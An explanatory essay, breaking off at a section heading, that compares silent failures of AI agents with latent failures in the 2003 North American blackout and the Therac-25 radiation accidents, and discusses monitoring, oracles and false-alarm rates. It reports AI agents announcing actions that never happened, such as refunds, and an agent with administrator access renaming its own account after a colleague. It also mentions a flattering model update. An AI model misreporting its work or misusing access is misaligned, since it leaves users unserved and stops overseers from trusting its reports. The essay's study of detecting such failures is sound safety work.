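# Latent failures and silent data corruption as precedents for errors by AI agents

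## What counts as a hidden failure in organizations, software, chips and AI agents

A hidden failure is a wrong result that raises no alarm and that nobody notices when it happens. Suppose a traveller asks an airline's AI agent to move her flight to the 12th and add a checked bag. The agent moves the flight but never adds the bag, then tells her in a friendly message that everything is in order. She thanks it and logs off. No program crashed, no error code appeared, and the conversation was short and polite, so she doesn't learn about the mistake until she reaches the check-in desk.

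This traveller is fictional, but researchers have documented the pattern. *FAMA* (2026), a framework for diagnosing agents that use tools, calls it "incomplete fulfillment", meaning that the agent ends the interaction before it has met every part of the request. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) counted a similar failure, in which the agent announces an action that never took place, such as a $686 refund that does not appear in the database. The count covers 9,876 runs by eight families of models on tau2-bench, a public test suite in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecom company. Of the 1,730 runs that failed, 616 ended with such an announcement.

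An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a booking database or a web browser, and acting on their results. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, assembles the model's input, executes the tool calls and keeps track of the run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as the model and the harness together. A trajectory is the full record of one run, including its messages, tool calls, tool results and final answer. Telemetry is a much thinner record of the signals that a deployed system stores automatically, namely error codes, timings and what users do next, such as complaining or coming back.

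Operators of power grids, medical machines, airliners and large computer fleets had to deal with hidden failures long before language models existed. They developed practices for finding these failures, including scheduled inspections, tasks with known answers, redundant computation and checksums. Which of these practices also work for AI agents, and what assumptions does each one need, given that its inventors designed it for equipment such as relief valves or processors?

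### Why the usual signals stay quiet

The most natural sign that an AI has failed is an unhappy user. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) examines how often users give that sign. The study used Claude Opus 4.6 to label 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of exchanges with ChatGPT, an older model, from 2023 and 2024. Claude marked 62,557 conversations as failures of some kind. In 79% of those the user gave no overt sign of a problem, in 12% the user did, and the remaining 9% were mixed.

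These are chats, though, not agent runs. In 63% of the conversations there is only one question and one answer, so the user had no later turn in which to object. Among longer conversations the invisible share falls to 50%, which is still high. Potts and Sudhof also put 2,000 of the old questions to four newer models. Failures were much rarer and most were still invisible, but all of these exchanges had a single turn, so they are weak evidence that failures remain invisible with newer models.

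The evidence is more direct for agents, because a benchmark can compare people's impressions with the outcome. *GAUGE* (2026), a study of evaluation with simulated users, had a human panel rate customer-service conversations on five scales, including satisfaction and perceived helpfulness. No scale had a correlation with task success stronger than 0.17 in either direction. When the researchers degraded an agent in stages, task success fell sharply while satisfaction stayed flat. One transcript broke off mid-task and earned a success score of zero, yet it received the highest human rating of all the degraded versions, 4.6 out of 7.

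The likely reason is that a customer in a chat window can't see the database, so she judges the conversation. Advani's data give this explanation slight support. In the airline and retail tasks, where only the agent can change the records, false claims of success made up 45% and 48% of the failures. In the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can check the state independently, the share was 3%. Advani warns that one such domain, with 15 cases, cannot establish the cause.

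A log without errors is weak evidence that an agent completed its task. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) defines a silent failure as a run that misses its goal without an exception, an error code or a spike in response time. In one of the paper's airline runs, the agent looked up the customer's details and then passed the case to a human colleague with a courteous message, without making the reservation change that the task required. No tool call returned an error. Even a logged "success" may not mean that the agent succeeded. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in email, payment and shopping apps, two of the four agent designs that Advani examined wrote "success" in the status field every time they finished, regardless of the outcome.

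A passed test has a different weakness, which is that the specification it checks against may be incomplete. Advani cites work by Cao and colleagues (2026) on an earlier version of the same customer-service benchmark. Between 27% and 78% of the runs scored as successes broke a procedural rule, for example by skipping a required policy check. They passed because the test checked only the final database state, which was correct.

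### Fault, error and failure

Dependable computing, the branch of engineering concerned with systems that people can justifiably trust, has precise terms for such cases. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of the error, or what investigators judge to be the cause.

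In the traveller's case, the failure is a booking without a bag. The error is the earlier state in which the agent's working list of open items no longer included the bag. The fault is harder to identify, and might be in the model's training, a harness that trimmed the conversation to save space, or a badly worded tool description.

In this vocabulary, service is correct when it fulfils the system's function, and the written specification is only a description of that function. A result can therefore meet the specification and still be a failure, in which case the fault lies in the specification. Avižienis and colleagues add that people may recognize such a failure only later, through its consequences.

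A fault can also lie dormant until some input activates it. An error may do no harm, for instance because a later step overwrites it, and it remains latent as long as no message or signal indicates its presence. When a component fails, its failure acts as a fault on whatever depends on it, forming a chain. Other fields have their own terms for parts of this chain. In organizations, the psychologist James Reason's "latent conditions" are weaknesses that earlier decisions left in a system, and in chips, "silent data corruption" is a wrong value that the hardware computes or stores without reporting an error.

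Wang and colleagues applied the terms fault, error and failure to agents. In one trajectory they discuss, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where a code repository was. Logged in as an administrator, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. The fault was the decision to rename an account instead of searching the directory. The error was the assumption, which stayed in the agent's context, that the message had reached Alex. The failure was that the run ended with no repository copied and a wrong name in the company's records.

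They then examined 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together. The fault entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the symptom appeared a median of 67% of the run later. In 72% of the runs, the trajectory contained evidence against the error before the failure occurred, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. One instance of Claude annotated each trajectory. Because every run in the statistics had failed, the study cannot show how often successful runs contain contrary evidence that no agent used. A monitor that raised an alarm at every contradiction might therefore raise many false alarms.

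### Components that stop and components that carry on

A component that stops when it fails is comparatively easy to handle. Avižienis and colleagues call a system fail-stop if its failures are, to an acceptable extent, only halts, and fail-silent if it delivers no output at all when it fails. Other components can notice the missing output and take over, but they get no such signal from a component that keeps running and produces wrong output.

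The term "silent failure" has two meanings. In the 2004 taxonomy, it means the complete absence of output. Writers on AI agents use it for a run that produces plenty of fluent output but a wrong result, and it has that meaning below when applied to agents. In the 2004 taxonomy's terms, such a run is a content failure (the information is wrong) that is also unsignaled (no warning reaches the user).

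Engineers can design a system to fail only in ways they specify in advance, often by halting. Agent software sometimes carries on after a failure instead. Wang and colleagues searched the raw logs of 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a system in which one model, the orchestrator, directs several others. In 26 of them, a content filter at the model's provider had shut down the orchestrator, and the harness then gave a final answer that no agent had produced. This turned a crash, which is normally hard to miss, into a wrong answer that looked ordinary. The count comes from a plain text search, so it does not depend on Claude's annotation.

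### Gray failure and differential observability

Cloud operators have long dealt with machines that are only partly working. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) draws on incidents in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, where spare components made up for crashed ones but often could not make up for ones that kept running with faults. In one type of incident, a virtual machine had severe network problems, caused for example by a driver bug. The manager program that detects failures relied on heartbeats, short periodic messages that show a machine is running. A program on the host computer forwarded these heartbeats without using the virtual machine's faulty network connection, so the manager recorded the machine as healthy and did not start recovery. The customer's applications suffered until the customer reported the problem.

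Huang and colleagues call it differential observability when one party suffers from a failure that the party responsible for detecting and repairing it does not notice. By their definition, a system experiences gray failure when at least one application that uses it observes a problem and the system's own observer does not. This is one of four possible combinations, since the application and the observer may each see a problem or not.

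| | The system's observer registers no problem | The system's observer registers a problem |
|---|---|---|
| **The user notices no problem** | No failure | Early warning, and a chance to repair before users suffer (or a false alarm) |
| **The user notices a problem** | Gray failure | Ordinary failure, such as a crash, with repair soon to follow |

The case of the traveller's missing bag belongs in the top left cell, which Huang and colleagues count as no failure, and moves down to the gray cell only when she reaches the airport. Counting the top left cell as no failure is sensible for a cloud service, because the network has done its job if an application's data arrive intact and on time. But an agent's user can believe she has been well served when she hasn't, and the table doesn't include a third party who knows the right answer.

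This affects the remedies too. Huang and colleagues propose that cloud operators measure what applications experience, for example by sending test traffic between servers, and that they pool observations from many components. Both measures bring the observer's view closer to the user's, but when the user accepts a wrong result, a monitor that reproduces the user's view will miss the error too. Gray failures in the cloud also tend to grow from minor faults to degraded service to an outage, which the detector then registers, whereas an error like the missing bag does not escalate in this way.

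The heartbeat example applies better to AI agents. A heartbeat is evidence only about the path it travels. An agent's closing message is similarly limited, because the model can write "all set" whether or not anything in the database has changed.

### Oracles, delays and false alarms

An oracle is any means of deciding whether an output is correct. On tau2-bench, each task comes with the database state it should produce, and the oracle is a program that compares the actual state with it. An airline has no such predefined end states for real customers, because nobody knows in advance what each of them will ask for. A common substitute is a second language model that reads the agent's trajectory and judges whether the result is correct.

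Advani tried five such judges with five sets of instructions, and also gave some of them the full task specification. Advani scored them by AUROC, here the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is chance. No combination exceeded 0.65. The judges tended to treat confident closing language as evidence of completion, and false successes contain a lot of that language.

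Checking the actual state of the world catches more hidden failures. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate websites for simulated users with different profiles. Of 800 failed cases, 56% passed as done at delivery, and 27% still did after a check of the site's state. The 56% includes runs in which the agent rightly stopped at the user's request, so a verdict of "done" was not always a mistake.

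Detection latency is the time between a failure and the moment someone learns of it. If the agent leaves out the traveller's bag on the 1st and she finds out at the check-in desk on the 12th, the latency is eleven days. An agent that handles 1,000 requests a day and makes the same mistake on 7% of them will produce 770 bad results in those eleven days.

A monitor can shorten this delay, but it can also miss a failure (a missed detection) or flag a run that has none (a false alarm). Advani built a lightweight detector, a statistical classifier that works from word patterns in the trajectory. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, and half of its alarms were false. The left column below applies roughly these rates to 1,000 runs that contain 70 false successes, about the proportion in Advani's data excluding runs that failed without a clear false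 claim. The right column uses the same detector but assumes false successes are rarer.

| | 70 false successes in 1,000 runs | 10 false successes in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Caught | 50 | 7 |
| Missed | 20 | 3 |
| False alarms | 50 | 53 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 50% | 12% |

The detector is equally good in both columns and raises a false alarm on about 5% of the good runs in each. But the right column has so many more good runs than bad ones that seven out of eight alarms are false. Even the left column is a favourable case. When Advani trained the detector on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, its AUROC fell from above 0.8 to below 0.7.

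Naagarajan and Streif found the same effect with a detector that uses the model's internal activations instead of its words. With the threshold set to flag 10% of good runs, a quarter of its alarms were correct if 5% of all runs failed, and 6% were correct if 1% failed. They recommend using such a monitor to rank runs for human review, so the reviewers still need an oracle to tell which runs failed.

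## The 2003 North American blackout and Reason's model of latent conditions

The false-alarm figures above hold only if the monitor is running. On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, stopped working, and the operators did not find out for about an hour and a half. In that time, three of the company's main transmission lines failed. Shortly after four o'clock, a blackout spread across eight American states and Ontario, cutting off power to about 50 million people.

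Accident investigators often explain events like the 2003 blackout with James Reason's model of latent conditions. In this model, a mistake on the day causes an accident only if the system already has weaknesses that let the mistake do damage, and those weaknesses are usually much older. The blackout is a good test of the model because two official inquiries reconstructed the afternoon almost minute by minute.

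### Active failures and latent conditions

In *Human error*, an article for doctors, Reason (2000) contrasts two ways of responding to mistakes. In the person approach, managers look for the individual who made the mistake and respond with retraining, new procedures or discipline. In the system approach, they assume that people will always make mistakes and investigate why the defences against them failed. Reason favours the system approach, partly because the same circumstances tend to provoke similar errors whoever is on duty, and removing the person who made the latest error leaves those circumstances unchanged.

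Reason defines active failures as the unsafe acts of people in direct contact with the system, such as slips, mistakes and breaches of procedure. Their effect is immediate and usually short-lived. His example is Chernobyl, where the operators switched off one safety system after another. Latent conditions come from decisions by designers, builders, procedure writers and senior managers, and they may lie dormant for years until they combine with an active failure and a local trigger. He compares them to "resident pathogens", germs that live in a body without yet making it ill.

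A latent condition can make errors more likely, for example through time pressure, fatigue or poor equipment. It can also leave a lasting gap in a defence, such as an alarm nobody trusts or a procedure nobody can follow. Hazardous industries have many layers of defence, including automatic shutdowns, human operators and administrative rules. Reason pictures these layers as slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice is usually harmless, but an accident happens when the holes in many slices briefly line up.

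In the 1990 book, as Wiegmann, Wood and colleagues recount, Reason wrote of "latent failures", and he later replaced "failures" with "conditions". The change makes sense because, as he wrote in the 2000 article, the decisions behind such weaknesses "may be mistaken, but they need not be". A manager who divides a limited budget sensibly will still leave something underfunded, and "failure" would wrongly imply that she had made a mistake.

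Reason thinks the distinction between active failures and latent conditions helps managers decide where to put their effort. The exact form of the next active failure is hard to foresee, but latent conditions exist beforehand, so people can look for them and remove them. He compares active failures to mosquitoes, which keep coming however many are swatted, and latent conditions to the swamps where they breed. Removing latent conditions means working on the team, the task, the workplace and the institution as well as the individual. For more on this approach, he refers readers to his 1997 book, *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*.

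### An afternoon without alarms

Power grid operators can't watch every line and every voltage at once, so their computer sounds an alarm when a switch changes state or a reading passes its limit. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the last valid alarm reached FirstEnergy's control room at 14:14. The alarm program then stalled on a single event, and new data piled up behind it.

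The rest of the computer system kept collecting correct measurements and sending them to neighbouring organizations. FirstEnergy's operators could have read the same measurements by paging through their screens, but they took the absence of alarms to mean that nothing had changed. At 14:27 one of their 345-kilovolt lines touched a tree, shut off and reconnected itself. American Electric Power, the utility at the other end of the line, phoned five minutes later to ask about it. FirstEnergy's operator had no alarm on record and dismissed the information as wrong or irrelevant.

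At 14:41 the server that hosted the alarm program failed. A backup server took over, but it received the program in its stalled state and failed 13 minutes later. Each failure automatically paged the company's computer staff, who restarted the first server by 15:08. Its diagnostics showed every expected process running, so the staff believed they had fixed the problem. But the alarm program was still frozen, and they did not ask the control room whether alarms were coming in. Some paper charts in that room had also stopped recording while the servers were down. The paper kept scrolling, but the pens drew straight lines at the last valid reading, and the investigators found no indication that anyone noticed.

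Three 345-kilovolt lines failed between 15:05 and 15:41, each because it touched an overgrown tree. None was overloaded, and the first was carrying only 44% of its rated load. At 15:42, 88 minutes after the last alarm, an operator told the computer staff that the alarms were not working. NERC, then the North American Electric Reliability Council, was the industry body that wrote the grid's reliability rules, and it ran the second inquiry. Its report, *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, published in July 2004, says the operators first suspected that the alarms had failed more than 90 minutes after the last one.

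By then the remedies had become risky. Only a complete restart would have fixed the alarm program, and the staff decided against it because the grid looked precarious and the operators would have had even less information during the restart. At 16:05:57 another line failed, and NERC judged that from then on the existing protection could hardly have stopped the cascade. FirstEnergy's operators had 24 minutes to act before that failure, but with working alarms they would have had an hour, starting from the first of the three earlier line failures. NERC calculated that cutting 2,000 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron after the third line failure could have halted the cascade in northeastern Ohio.

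The cause of the stall took much longer to find. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) describes how engineers at GE Energy, which made the software, searched about a million lines of code. They reproduced the crash only after inserting deliberate delays into the program while feeding it alarms. About eight weeks after the blackout, they identified a race condition, a defect that appears only when two processes act at the same moment. During a window of milliseconds, both processes had gained permission to write to the same data, which corrupted the data and sent the alarm program into an endless loop.

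Mike Unum, a manager at GE Energy, told The Register that the software had run for more than three million hours without showing the defect, and he doubted that more testing would have found it. That record was still compatible with nearly one such failure a year among GE's customers. If failures arrive at a constant rate, three million hours without one rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, only rates above about one per million hours. GE had more than 100 customers for the system, and a hundred installations running day and night accumulate 876,000 hours a year. Peter Neumann of the research institute SRI International blamed the makers of critical systems, who in his view neglect what researchers already know about robust design.

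### Sorting the causes

Most of these events fit one of Reason's categories. A failed defence is a layer that should have stopped the accident but did not.

| Event or circumstance | Category | Reason for the label |
|---|---|---|
| Coding error in the alarm program | Latent condition | It lay dormant until a rare combination of alarms occurred |
| No warning when the alarm program stops | Latent condition | The gap existed from long before the accident |
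| Trees close to the lines | Latent condition | They grew over several years under the existing maintenance programme |
| Voluntary reliability rules, and none on tree clearance | Latent condition | Outside bodies could not compel FirstEnergy to correct weaknesses |
| Alarm program stalls | Failed defence | The operators lost their main source of warnings |
| Backup server fails | Failed defence | It took over the stalled program along with everything else |
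| Regional coordinator misses the line failures | Failed defence | It had incomplete tools and partly outdated data |
| Computer staff do not test the alarms or tell the operators | Active failure | The omission prolonged the blindness directly |
| Operator dismisses the neighbouring utility's call | Active failure | He did not follow up a correct warning |

The two active failures look less blameworthy given the conditions behind them. FirstEnergy had no procedure for testing its monitoring tools after a repair, or for ensuring that its operators always knew whether those tools were working. The operator who dismissed the phone call was comparing it with a console that showed no trouble. The failure of the alarms disabled a second defence, because the operators could protect the system only as long as the alarms informed them.

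The trees best illustrate why Reason dropped the word "failure", although both inquiries hold FirstEnergy responsible for them. The company cleared vegetation on a five-year cycle, which was normal in the industry. A specialist study for the task force found that its practices were within the common range, but that this range was too lax. FirstEnergy also flew over each line twice a year. Notes from the 2001 and 2002 flights recorded many trees that needed cutting, and those from the spring of 2003 recorded fewer. The task force concluded that observers in the air cannot judge the gap between a tree and the line above it.

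Oversight was weak at each level above the company. The regional coordinator, the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), received signals that switches had opened on FirstEnergy's grid, but its software did not link them to the loss of a line. FirstEnergy had not signed the agreement that would have given MISO authority over it. The regional reliability council had never independently reviewed the voltage limits FirstEnergy used. NERC found seven violations of its rules on the day of the blackout, but it had no legal power to enforce those rules. It also acknowledged that studies of earlier blackouts had identified the same problems with trees, training and displays, and that NERC and some regional councils had not systematically tracked whether companies acted on the studies' advice.

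### A monitor needs its own sign of life

A silent alarm console can mean that the grid is healthy or that the alarm system has failed, and an operator with only the console can't tell which. The task force notes that an alarm system can also warn operators when it fails. FirstEnergy's system had no such function, and NERC puts this lack first in its list of causes.

A running process is not necessarily a working one. At 15:08, the diagnostics found the alarm program running, but it was stuck in a loop and could not produce alarms. A stronger test feeds an artificial fault into the system and checks that an alarm appears on the operator's screen. NERC concluded that full testing after the restart would have exposed the problem as early as 15:08. Even that would have been 54 minutes after the stall, so the test has to run at regular intervals as well as after repairs. It also has to report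 by a route that does not depend on the component under test. The computer staff received their first automatic page at 14:20, but the pages that afternoon reported failed remote terminals and servers, and none reported that the alarm program had stopped.

An easier method is to check whether the lack of alarms is plausible. NERC notes that on a typical day scores of routine alarms would have printed in those 90 minutes. If "scores" means only 40, and alarms arrive independently at a steady rate, the average is 8.9 alarms in 20 minutes, and the chance that any given 20 minutes pass without one is e^(−8.9), or about 1 in 7,000. Real alarms tend to come in bursts, so quiet spells are more common than that. Still, a program that flagged every 20-minute silence would have flagged this one at 14:34, half an hour before the first of the three lines failed.

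Both methods suit monitors of AI agents. The detector in the earlier example raises about 100 alarms in 1,000 runs, so a day of 1,000 runs with no alarm almost certainly means that the detector has stopped working. An operator can also plant a known-bad run, such as the booking without a bag, and check that it reaches a human reviewer. A later section describes dead checks in one working agent system. Advani found two agent designs in which the status field reads "success" after every run, so the field is no more informative than a chart pen stuck at its last reading.

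A planted case can show that a monitor is running and recognizes that kind of failure, but the monitor may still miss every other kind. FirstEnergy's alarm program would have passed any such test at 14:13, with the race condition still in it.

### What the task force recommended

The task force made 46 recommendations and put the most weight on making reliability rules compulsory, with penalties. It proposed that independent experts test and certify control-room monitoring computers every year. It also wanted companies to train operators and computer staff to recognize abnormal behaviour in automated systems, since on 14 August neither group understood what the other needed to know. According to The Register, it asked governments to require every utility with the same GE software to confirm that it had dealt with the defect. GE replied that it had sent a patch to all its customers the previous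 autumn.

The task force asked for enforceable standards for tree clearance and a public maintenance plan from each company every year. It also supported NERC's plan to audit the readiness of all grid operators, but wanted the first round finished in two years instead of three. Nearly all of this is swamp-draining in Reason's sense, because it targets standing arrangements rather than individual operators' mistakes. The central recommendation was not carried out until June 2007, when compliance became mandatory and enforceable, as Bhatt and Myrda report in *10th Anniversary of Great Northeast Blackout*.

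### Objections to the model

Reason's model is very popular with safety professionals. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* quotes an expert who once saw six conference speakers in a row show a Swiss cheese diagram. Critics complain that the diagram explains little, because it does not specify what a hole is, why it opens or why several line up. The same paper describes holes that open and close at random and an accident that occurs when they align by chance. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), an article about AI and the study of disasters, likewise calls it an older model that assumes random failure and that safety science has since left behind.

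This criticism slightly misstates Reason's account. He names two sources of holes, active failures and latent conditions, and says that mishaps are "far from being random" and fall into recurrent patterns. But the criticism is correct that he doesn't explain how holes come to line up, beyond saying that they do so momentarily.

Some of the failures in the 2003 blackout shared a cause. Three lines failed within 36 minutes, which NERC considered extremely unlikely to happen by chance in calm weather with properly cleared routes. Overgrown trees caused all three failures. The alarm failure may also have been connected to the state of the grid, since the defect needed an unusual combination of alarm conditions and a grid under strain is likely to produce more of those. If so, the alarm program was most likely to fail just when the operators needed it. Reason's model allows one latent condition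 to open holes in several layers, but someone who takes the picture literally may multiply the layers' failure rates together and get a risk that is far too low. The later section on the Knight–Leveson experiment examines this error in detail.

Another objection is that, in hindsight, almost any decision made before an accident can look like a pathogen. To limit this, NERC counted something as a cause only if the blackout could not have happened without it, and required that all the causes together be enough to produce the blackout. It lists 23 other deficiencies separately, a few of which it considered unrelated to the blackout. Even so, the two inquiries disagreed about what counted as a cause. The task force's first group of causes is FirstEnergy's failure to understand how close the Cleveland area was to a voltage collapse. NERC lists this among the other deficiencies because a voltage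 collapse did not start the sequence. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques*, which classes Reason's model among those that describe a chain of events, makes the general point that an accident model's assumptions shape the results of an analysis.

Reason partly answers this. He calls latent conditions inevitable, so he would expect investigators to find them everywhere, and he claims that people can also find them before an accident. The records from before August 2003 support that claim. Inspectors had noted the trees, FirstEnergy's staff knew that the alarm program had failed before (though never in this way), and studies of previous blackouts had warned about both trees and operators' displays. But Reason's article does not give a way to rank latent conditions. A manager with two dozen known deficiencies needs to decide which to fix first, and that is much easier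 to judge after the accident.

Other theorists go further and reject chains and layers altogether. As Kroll and colleagues summarize the engineer Nancy Leveson's work, accidents emerge from the way the parts of a system interact, and can happen even when every part works as specified. Sidney Dekker describes a drift towards failure, in which an organization slowly loses its discipline in maintenance and procedure. Erik Hollnagel looks for the origins of accidents in the variability of normal work. If they are right, an investigator who searches for a broken layer may not find one.

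The blackout partly supports these critics. MISO and the neighbouring utility had accurate data about FirstEnergy's grid throughout, while the operators who could act on it believed the grid was fine. Communication failed between parts that were mostly working. But an endless loop and a tree in a power line are component failures, and NERC found that removing any one of the blackout's causes, including the missing alarm check, could have prevented it. The layered model is enough to show that such a check was missing. The systems view better explains why the company, the regional council and NERC had never asked for one. However, Reason's "latent conditions" already include management and procedures, so the two views are closer than the critics suggest.

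### Latent conditions in agent deployments

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, apply this tradition to AI agents. One of their models is the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which aviation investigators use to sort causes into organizational influences, unsafe supervision, preconditions and unsafe acts. Wiegmann and colleagues describe Reason's own theory using nearly the same four levels.

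Ezell and colleagues replace these with three kinds of factor. System factors are features of the agent that stay the same across uses, such as its training data, training methods, standing instructions (the system prompt) and harness. Contextual factors are specific to a particular use, such as the task, the available tools and the information the agent encounters. Cognitive errors are faults in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. They are the most direct causes of the incident, and they result from the system and contextual factors.

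A cognitive error therefore corresponds roughly to Reason's active failure. Latent conditions are spread over the other two categories, and the cases Ezell and colleagues collect show several types:

- **Permissions.** One agent had remote access to its user's computer and made unintended changes that left the machine unusable. Access beyond what the task needs does no harm until the model makes a mistake, and then it determines how large the damage is.
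- **Prompts.** In May 2025 a change to the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot of the company xAI, led it to raise claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.
- **Missing or partial checks.** A harness may pass on only some of a program's error messages, so that a coding agent leaves a bug in place because it never received the relevant one. That agent is in much the same position as FirstEnergy's operators.

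Reason's point that the underlying decisions need not be mistaken also applies to AI development. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI said that several changes to the model's training had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the problem in combination. A reviewer who examined any one of these changes might reasonably have approved it.

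The comparison is inexact, though, because FirstEnergy's alarm failure affected one control room while the same software kept working at other utilities. A bad line in a system prompt affects every run of the agent at once, which makes it more damaging but also easier to find, because the same error should recur. Reason also regards people's ability to compensate when something goes wrong as one of a system's most important safeguards. That safeguard failed on 14 August, when the operators received several correct warnings by telephone and did not act on them. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that in most of the failed runs where the evidence contradicted an error, no agent used that evidence.

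Investigators can use the framework of Ezell and colleagues to form hypotheses about causes, but they need records to test them. Ezell and colleagues ask developers and deployers to keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools, and to give investigators access on request. Public databases of AI incidents rely on voluntary reports and usually lack sensitive material such as the agent's written reasoning.

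Kroll and colleagues argue that many people concerned with AI safety treat AI as too new for established safety science to apply, and therefore repeat errors that researchers documented after earlier disasters. By their account, most current work tries to improve a component, for example by training the model to behave better, testing it on benchmarks or adding filters. Good results on such tests are necessary, they write, but safety depends on the whole arrangement of people, incentives, procedures and software around the model. They recommend senior safety posts, rewards for habitual sceptics, traceable decisions and honest self-examination after near misses.

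Much of their evidence consists of disasters such as the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. Cases chosen because a disaster happened cannot show how many organizations with the same habits never had one. Their best AI example is a program that selected patients for extra medical care, using past healthcare costs as a stand-in for the severity of illness. Black patients in the United States spend less on care than others with the same conditions, so the program underestimated their needs. A monitor that compared its predictions with actual costs would not have detected this problem, and adding a second monitor of the same kind would not have helped.

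The blackout is a reason not to push this argument too far, because a simple technical check could have prevented it. But that check would have needed an organization that wanted to know whether its alarms worked. Reason makes reporting central to such an organization, and the other analyses depend on it too. Ezell and colleagues begin their analysis once somebody knows that an incident has occurred, and the self-examination that Kroll and colleagues want requires somebody to have noticed a near miss. In 2003, investigators could work backwards from the power failure to the alarms that had not sounded. But when an agent leaves a bag off a booking, an investigation can begin only if the traveller finds out and complains.

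## The Therac-25 radiation machine and the limits of user reports

A complaint doesn't guarantee an investigation either. On 3 June 1985 a woman in Marietta, Georgia, was having radiation treatment after breast cancer surgery when she felt a "red-hot sensation". She told the technician, "You burned me," and the technician replied that this was not possible. The hospital's physicist later estimated that she had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation), compared with about 200 rads in a typical single dose.

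The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled accelerator built by the Canadian state company AECL. Hospitals in the United States and Canada had eleven of them, and between June 1985 and January 1987 six patients received massive overdoses. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and regulators' files. They had no access to details of AECL's software development, so they inferred much of their account of it from the company's correspondence.

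| Hospital and date | Estimated dose (rads) | First explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | 15,000–20,000 | The disease, or a normal reaction to treatment |
| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | 13,000–17,000 | Overdose, blamed on a faulty switch |
| Yakima, Washington, December 1985 | Unknown, but lower than in 1987 | A heating pad, then "cause unknown" |
| Tyler, Texas, March 1986 | 16,500–25,000 | An electric shock |
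| Tyler, Texas, April 1986 | About 25,000 in a later test | Overdose, suspected at once |
| Yakima, Washington, January 1987 | 8,000–10,000 | Overdose, suspected within days |

The first four explanations were wrong, though for Hamilton Leveson and Turner say only that a software error is the more probable cause.

### Eight seconds at the keyboard

The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays, which it produced by firing a much stronger electron beam at a target. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each mode. The danger lay in a mismatch, with the strong beam switched on while the turntable stood in the position for electrons. In Tyler the defect produced this mismatch in five steps:

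1. The operator typed "x" for X-ray out of habit and moved down the form to the command line at the bottom. The program recorded that data entry was complete.
2. One routine looked up the settings for an X-ray beam and began to adjust the magnets that bend the beam, which took about eight seconds.
3. Within those eight seconds the operator noticed her slip, moved the cursor up, changed "x" to "e" for electrons and returned to the bottom line.
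4. The magnet routine should have stopped when she edited the form. But it looked for edits only while a certain flag was set, and it cleared that flag on the first of several passes, so it missed the change.
5. Another routine, running at the same time, did pick up the change and turned the turntable to the electron position.

The screen now showed a correct prescription and the message "beam ready". According to Leveson and Turner, the software seems to have contained no check that the beam settings and the turntable matched. Like the defect in FirstEnergy's alarm program, this one depended on the timing of two processes, and it appeared only when the operator typed quickly. The operator in Tyler could correct the form quickly because she was experienced and because AECL, after earlier complaints about slow data entry, had let operators copy values by pressing the return key.

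### Messages that operators learned to dismiss

On 21 March 1986 the Tyler operator started the beam, and the machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54". A sheet on the side of the machine explained this as a "dose input 2" error. An AECL technician later testified that this meant the dose was either too high or too low. The display showed 6 units delivered of the 202 prescribed.

In fact he had received a massive overdose, concentrated on a spot about a centimetre across. The ion chambers that measure the dose had saturated, which made them read low. The operator therefore saw an apparent underdose, a familiar fault that, as far as she knew, had never hurt anyone, and she pressed "P" for "proceed". The patient was getting up from the table to fetch help when the second dose hit his arm. The video link to the treatment room was unplugged that day and the intercom was broken, so she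 didn't know anything was wrong until he pounded on the door. He died five months later.

*The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to Leveson and Turner's article, describes how operators became used to the machine's error messages. Many messages consisted of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual did not explain. Faults classed as serious required a complete reset. After lesser ones, including "Malfunction 54", the machine paused and the operator could resume with a single key up to five times. One operator testified that she had become insensitive to the messages and that her instructors had told her of "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose seemed virtually impossible.

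A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. Even at five a day, with 250 working days a year, the Tyler machine would have had about 2,500 harmless stops in the two years it ran before its first serious accident. An operator who stopped to investigate each one could have treated few patients. This is the false-alarm problem from the first section, made worse because the rare dangerous case produced the same display as the common harmless one.

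### The maker's denials

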